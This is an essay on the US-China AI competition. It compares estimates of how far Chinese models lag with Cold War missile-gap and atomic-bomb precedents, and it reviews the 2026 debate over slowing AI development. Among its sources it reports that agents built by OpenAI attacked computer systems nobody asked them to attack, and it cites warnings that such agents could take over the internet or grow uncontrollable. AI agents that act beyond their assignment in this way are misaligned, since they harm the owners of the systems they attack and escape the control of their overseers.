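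Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Efficient designs such as V3's also help, and companies can learn from published research. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in training is smaller than their advantage in chips.

### Who uses Chinese models

How widely AI models are used is harder to measure than how capable they are. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company has a complete record of who uses it. A download count can include people who tried the model once, and it understates use by a company that downloads it once for thousands of employees.

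Revenue is easier to check, though it leaves out people who use the models for free. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and, according to CAISI, had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and at about $65 billion in July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. The July valuation mostly reflects what investors expected Z.ai to earn later.

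Price is one reason to choose a Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla study that found Chinese open-weight models far cheaper to use than leading American ones. The saving is smaller for the newest models. The Chinese model K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

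Interconnects describes a market in which users widely adopt only a few open-weight models, and many people still pay for the best closed model. Once an open-weight model can do a task, it can make that task much cheaper, while companies with closed models move on to more valuable tasks. Chinese models could therefore take on a large share of routine work, such as sorting documents, while remaining several months behind on the hardest problems. The House committee's finding that Chinese models were widely used in the United States is compatible with an American lead in ability.

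### When progress speeds up

A three-month lag can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leading models are improving. It equals three points if the leader's score rises one point a month, and six if it rises two.

American progress seems to have sped up. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 with access to internal data. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's index of ability since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For all developers together, the figure was 1.4 times.

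The table below shows what these estimates would mean if the Chinese lag stayed at three months. It also includes the lowest and highest rates that METR would not find surprising for Anthropic.

| Speed compared with the earlier period | A three-month lag equals this much progress at the old speed |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low estimate for Anthropic) | 3.9 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 4.2 months |
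| 1.9 times (main estimate for Anthropic) | 5.7 months |
| 3 times (high estimate for Anthropic) | 9 months |

The difference in ability could therefore have almost doubled even if a headline reads "China still three months behind." Chinese companies would have to improve at the new speed just to stay three months behind.

Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models do not yet show such a large change. The average lag in October 2025 was about three months, or 7 points on its index, which is roughly 2.3 points per month. In the first five months of 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points, which is 2 points per month. Rounding could hide a modest acceleration but not a doubling. Over a longer period, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

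The METR estimate also rests on evidence that outsiders cannot check, as Eisenhower's doubts about Soviet bombers did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

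According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's evaluators guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. If American companies use strong models for research before releasing them, their lead could grow in months as well as in points. But Chinese researchers can also use AI, including K3.1 Pro and the American models on sale, so an acceleration in the United States need not leave them further behind.

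### Which claims the figures support

China is ahead in open-weight models, but not among all models on sale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, scored 337 on Raschka's index, compared with 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, which is a gap of about three months. When K3.1 Pro was released, it briefly led some of the leading American models on one index, but it did not have the highest score.

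"The lead is months" is the best supported of the common claims, as long as the speaker specifies the kind of ability. A reasonable estimate of the lag is three months on general tests in December 2026 and about five to seven months on the latest hacking tests. On private benchmarks, the lag has been as long as ten months. These figures all compare public models, and nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

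The American advantage in chips is so large that Huawei is unlikely to close it by 2028, but the figures do not show that the American lead in AI is secure. An equally large chip advantage in 2026 did not keep Chinese models from coming within months of American ones. The chip advantage could also shrink quickly if the United States sold China millions of H200s.

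## How the precedents are argued over in the AI debate

In September and October 2026, two American writers compared Chinese AI with Soviet missiles and drew opposite conclusions. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argued that the United States could always have caught up in missiles by building faster, but might never catch up in AI. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argued that people who think slower American development would let China win have misread China's capabilities. The two sides disagree about what China can do and about which mistake would do more harm.

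### The case that Americans are repeating a mistake

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could make cooperation harder even if there was no race. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety. And if someone won, they might hold far too much power. Most people who now invoke the missile gap are worried about the first danger.

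In his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, also at Cambridge, described two able, well-connected people who were wrong about the race they thought they were in. Leo Szilard, a physicist, pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, and Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND while believing in the missile gap. Belfield was writing for people whose fear of advanced AI might lead them to help speed it up.

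Belfield and Christian Ruhl made a similar argument to policy makers that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They used the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits badly with the dangers a country actually faces. In their view, mistaken races wasted money and did other harm. The rush to build ICBMs brought forward the time when a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Manhattan Project used 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944 and gave Soviet spies something to steal. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some races are worth running, and recommend better intelligence rather than less vigilance.

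Better intelligence alone might not have prevented the American missile buildup. The agencies cut their forecast of Soviet missiles in September 1961, and two days later McNamara still proposed building 1,000 Minutemen. Belfield and Ruhl also reassured readers in 2022 that America and its allies dominated chips, talent and the most influential AI research. The American advantage in chips is still enormous, but Chinese models are no more than a few months behind.

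Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, objecting to the claim that the two countries are racing towards a technology that would let the winner dominate the other for good. According to Transformer, he calls the claim dangerous partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer's article, whose author has written a paper with him, cites Chinese policy documents. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore" its development paths.

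These documents are good evidence of what Chinese leaders are telling officials to do now, but weaker evidence of what those leaders would do if they came to believe that general AI was close and would decide the contest.

### A threat that arrived early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, the CIA was still reporting that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. Its best guess was almost four years too late, and even its earliest date was about ten months too late.

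Spying explains part of the error. The Manhattan Project physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents had passed secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Analysts who assumed Soviet scientists were working without outside help would have expected them to take longer.

The Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, but it still led Truman to order work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950. This supports the view that what Chinese AI can do matters more than how far behind it is.

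Open-weight models strengthen this argument. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful, adaptable capability to the public. The Soviet bomb gave a weapon to one government, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can turn security fixes into working attacks, anyone with enough computing power to run the model gained that ability.

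The length of the lag still matters to defenders, because they can use the time to repair their systems. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House and later joined Anthropic, argues this in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He puts the American lead at six to nine months and says that having better hacking abilities for that long "really matters". Most hacking tests in 2026 found a somewhat shorter lead of four to seven months.

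The 1949 case also shows a problem with reasoning from famous false alarms. The phrase "missile gap" is well known, but the years after it, when officials forecast too few Soviet missiles, have no popular name. Szilard and Ellsberg show that intelligent insiders can be wrong about being in a race, but these two examples were chosen because the fear was mistaken, so they cannot show how often such fears are mistaken.

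People who favour action can be just as selective, for example by citing Pearl Harbor but not Team B. Some false alarms have left little trace because nobody acted on them. A fair estimate of how often warnings come true would have to include these, and threats that nobody warned about.

People who compare Chinese AI with Sputnik are also choosing their example. The comparison implies that the rival's strength is real and publicly visible, whereas "missile gap" implies that it is imaginary. Sputnik is the better comparison on that point for DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese models that followed, since anyone can run them.

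The space race also shows how far countries will go for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes research that uses the space race to explain why governments might compete in AI for status as well as security. If they do, showing that a Chinese model poses no military danger might not reassure the US government.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

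Some people think even a short lead in AI could settle the contest permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems take over most AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human researchers. The leader extends its lead and uses its systems to develop new weapons, such as missile defences or cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from striking back. It can then stop every rival's AI programme, by threats or force, at little risk to itself.

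Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began improving itself quickly. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* makes an economic version of the argument: if China were first to build AI that transformed its economy, its GDP could pull further and further ahead of America's.

One prediction of this kind will soon be testable. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor presentation in which Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. In December 2026 Moonshot was about three months behind Anthropic on general tests. The prediction may still come true because it concerns later models, but the lead has not yet started to grow out of reach.

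Thiessen takes his claim that a lost lead could be permanent from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a company that sells AI-based weapons. Brose argues that each generation of AI helps build the next, so a country that falls behind has worse tools for catching up. In Thiessen's view, a country behind in missiles only had to increase production. But people who believed in the missile gap did not think they would have time to build more missiles. The Gaither panel and Wohlstetter feared that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and decide the war in a few hours. The fear of an irreversible defeat therefore predates AI, and in 1960 it rested on a large overestimate of the Soviet missile force.

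Self-improvement would not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose AI ability doubles every three months in both countries, and China follows the same path three months behind. The American systems are then always twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, they are eight times as capable, but China still reaches each level three months after the United States. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure ability this neatly. But the example shows that to make its lead permanent, the leader would have to do something to stop its rival during those three months, or the rival would have to improve more slowly for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

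China is currently short of chips, so if AI does start to improve itself, the United States should be more likely than China to pull away. Anthropic likewise describes the American position as very strong and warns mainly against squandering it.

Many analysts doubt that the country leading in AI could stop its rival. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls a lead of three to six months militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, thinks the country that uses AI throughout society will gain more than the one with the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the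 political scientist James Fearon expects that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome.

Believers in a decisive lead would answer that most of these objections depend on today's pace of change continuing. If AI could design weapons and run factories, armed forces might no longer need years to absorb it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He and Aschenbrenner therefore differ mainly over how likely this is and whether governments are already racing towards it.

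The closest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to stop the Soviet programme. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that coming second, third or fourth in nuclear weapons made much difference in the Cold War, though it could have made an enormous difference during the Second World War. In his view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be more important than nuclear weapons, and on whether the United States and China are in a fight for survival or a long contest for advantage.

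### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In 1960 many Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles or soon would be, whereas most current warnings about AI are that the United States might lose its lead. CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) gives this warning in its title, and Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China. The missile gap was also largely a forecast, covering 1961 to 1963. Because the missile forecasts gave dates, satellite photographs could show that they were wrong, but no test of today's models can rule out losing the AI lead someday.

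Claims about the trend are easier to check. Another article in The Cipher Brief says that the assumed American lead has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. If that trend continued, China would soon be ahead. But by Epoch AI's measurements, the lag of open-weight models did not shrink between late 2025 and early 2026.

Missiles were also easier to count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so each side may overestimate its own strength. Chinese analysts have less evidence than American ones, because American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and do not release some models at all.

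This uncertainty could matter most for nuclear weapons. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers feared American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Americans had a similar fear about their bombers in 1957. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a fear can be dangerous even if unfounded, because a government that expects to lose its missiles may fire them early in a crisis.

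Some of the people who supply evidence about AI stand to gain from the policy, as Air Force intelligence did during the missile gap. Transformer reports that the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". AI companies have more control over the evidence than the Air Force did, because they build the models, run many of the tests and decide what outsiders may see. But their interests conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop it, so each has a reason to find faults in the other's claims. Outside testers such as CAISI and METR provide another check.

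Software is much easier to copy than a missile. Soviet spies could steal the design of a bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can run it immediately if they have enough chips. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from the history of Soviet spying that AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the first atomic bombs. Ord also concluded that rivals would stay close behind.

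If Ord is right, racing achieves less than its supporters hope, because the rival soon copies whatever the leader builds. But copying also makes a lead less safe to rely on. A missile force takes years to build and leaves signs that satellites can photograph, while China could close the gap in models overnight by stealing one file.

Missile-gap sceptics also worry that talk of a race could start one. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that when American companies warn Washington about falling behind, Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders believe that the loser will stay behind permanently, they have a strong reason to race. Samm Sacks of New America saw a smaller effect at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people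 in China to argue for safety rules.

That is one person's complaint, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want better AI. They published their national plan in 2017, before most of the American campaign about China had begun. The Soviet precedent is unclear too, since Soviet leaders were planning a larger missile force before the Kennedy build-up. American talk of a race may make China try harder, but it is unlikely to be the main reason China invests in AI.

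The comparison may understate the harm a false alarm could do. An unnecessary Minuteman missile was expensive and made the Soviet Union more nervous, but people controlled whether it was launched. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rushed AI programme might produce systems that nobody can control, which would endanger the winner as well as the loser. Hatz describes a mathematical model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner.

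### How likely a threat must be before acting

A simple rule shows how people can agree about history and still disagree about policy. Let C1 be the loss from racing against a threat that does not exist, and let C2 be the loss from ignoring one that is real. If p is the probability that the threat is real, racing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected loss of p × C2. Racing is better when p is greater than C1/(C1 + C2). The losses below are only illustrations.

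| Cost of a needless race (C1) | Cost of a missed threat (C2) | Race if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |

Suppose two people have read the same books on the missile gap and both think there is a 50 per cent chance that China will overtake the United States. One thinks a missed threat would be four times as bad as a needless race and wants to race. The other thinks the reverse and wants to hold back. They disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be and how dangerous it is to rush, and more research on Soviet missiles would not settle that.

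The rule assumes that racing removes the threat completely. If racing costs C1 whether or not the threat is real, and prevents only part of the harm, the threshold becomes C1 divided by the amount of harm prevented. Suppose racing costs 1 and the harm would cost 4. A policy that prevents all the harm is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real is above 25 per cent. One that prevents half needs a probability above 50 per cent, and one that prevents a fifth is never worthwhile. This matters because some past policies did little about the danger that prompted them. The trade agreement with Japan, for example, did not bring most American companies back to making DRAMs.

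The rule also assumes that racing does not make the threat more likely. Suppose that a needless race does 1 unit of harm, a missed threat does 4, and a race between the two countries does 3. If there is a 60 per cent chance that China will race whatever the United States does, the expected harm is 2.4 (0.6 × 4) from holding back and 2.2 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3) from racing, so racing is slightly better. But if an American race would raise the chance of a Chinese one to 90 per cent, the expected harm from racing rises to 2.8 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3), and holding back is better. This is the argument about self-fulfilling prophecies in numerical form, and it depends on how strongly China would react, which nobody knows.

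### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down because AI was now speeding up AI research and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with China.

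Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slowdown, but Trump called the concerns "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thought the risks were overblown. Leavy took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Hyams, who is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, wanted the two countries to make safety a shared priority in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026).

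Amodei does not think fear of China is a false alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls on chips. He and Trump both think losing to China would be very bad (C2 in the rule). They disagree much more about the danger of racing (C1), which Amodei considers serious and Trump dismisses.

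Both sides questioned their opponents' motives. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect leading companies from newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if an AI system caused serious damage. Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about whether the rules would mainly ruin the leading companies or protect them. Anthropic could gain from limits that held back its competitors, as Nvidia gains when companies race to buy chips.

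How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Amodei says that slowing down could be very useful if it allowed an extra year or two to make AI safer. If American progress fell to half its current speed while Chinese progress continued at full speed, a three-month lead would disappear after six months, and a nine-month lead after eighteen. On those assumptions, the United States would lose most or all of its lead before it had gained one extra year.

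But China might slow down too, either under an agreement, or because it lacked chips, or because its companies depend on copying American models and would have less to copy. Amodei says the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing, which is plausible if at least one of these things happens. This dispute therefore depends more on how much Chinese companies rely on American models than on how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1960.

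Ordinary safety rules would affect the race far less than halving the speed of development would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. This is one writer's rough estimate, but it would have to be far too low for testing requirements to give China the lead. Some measures would not require either country to slow down, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House took steps to set up with China in September.
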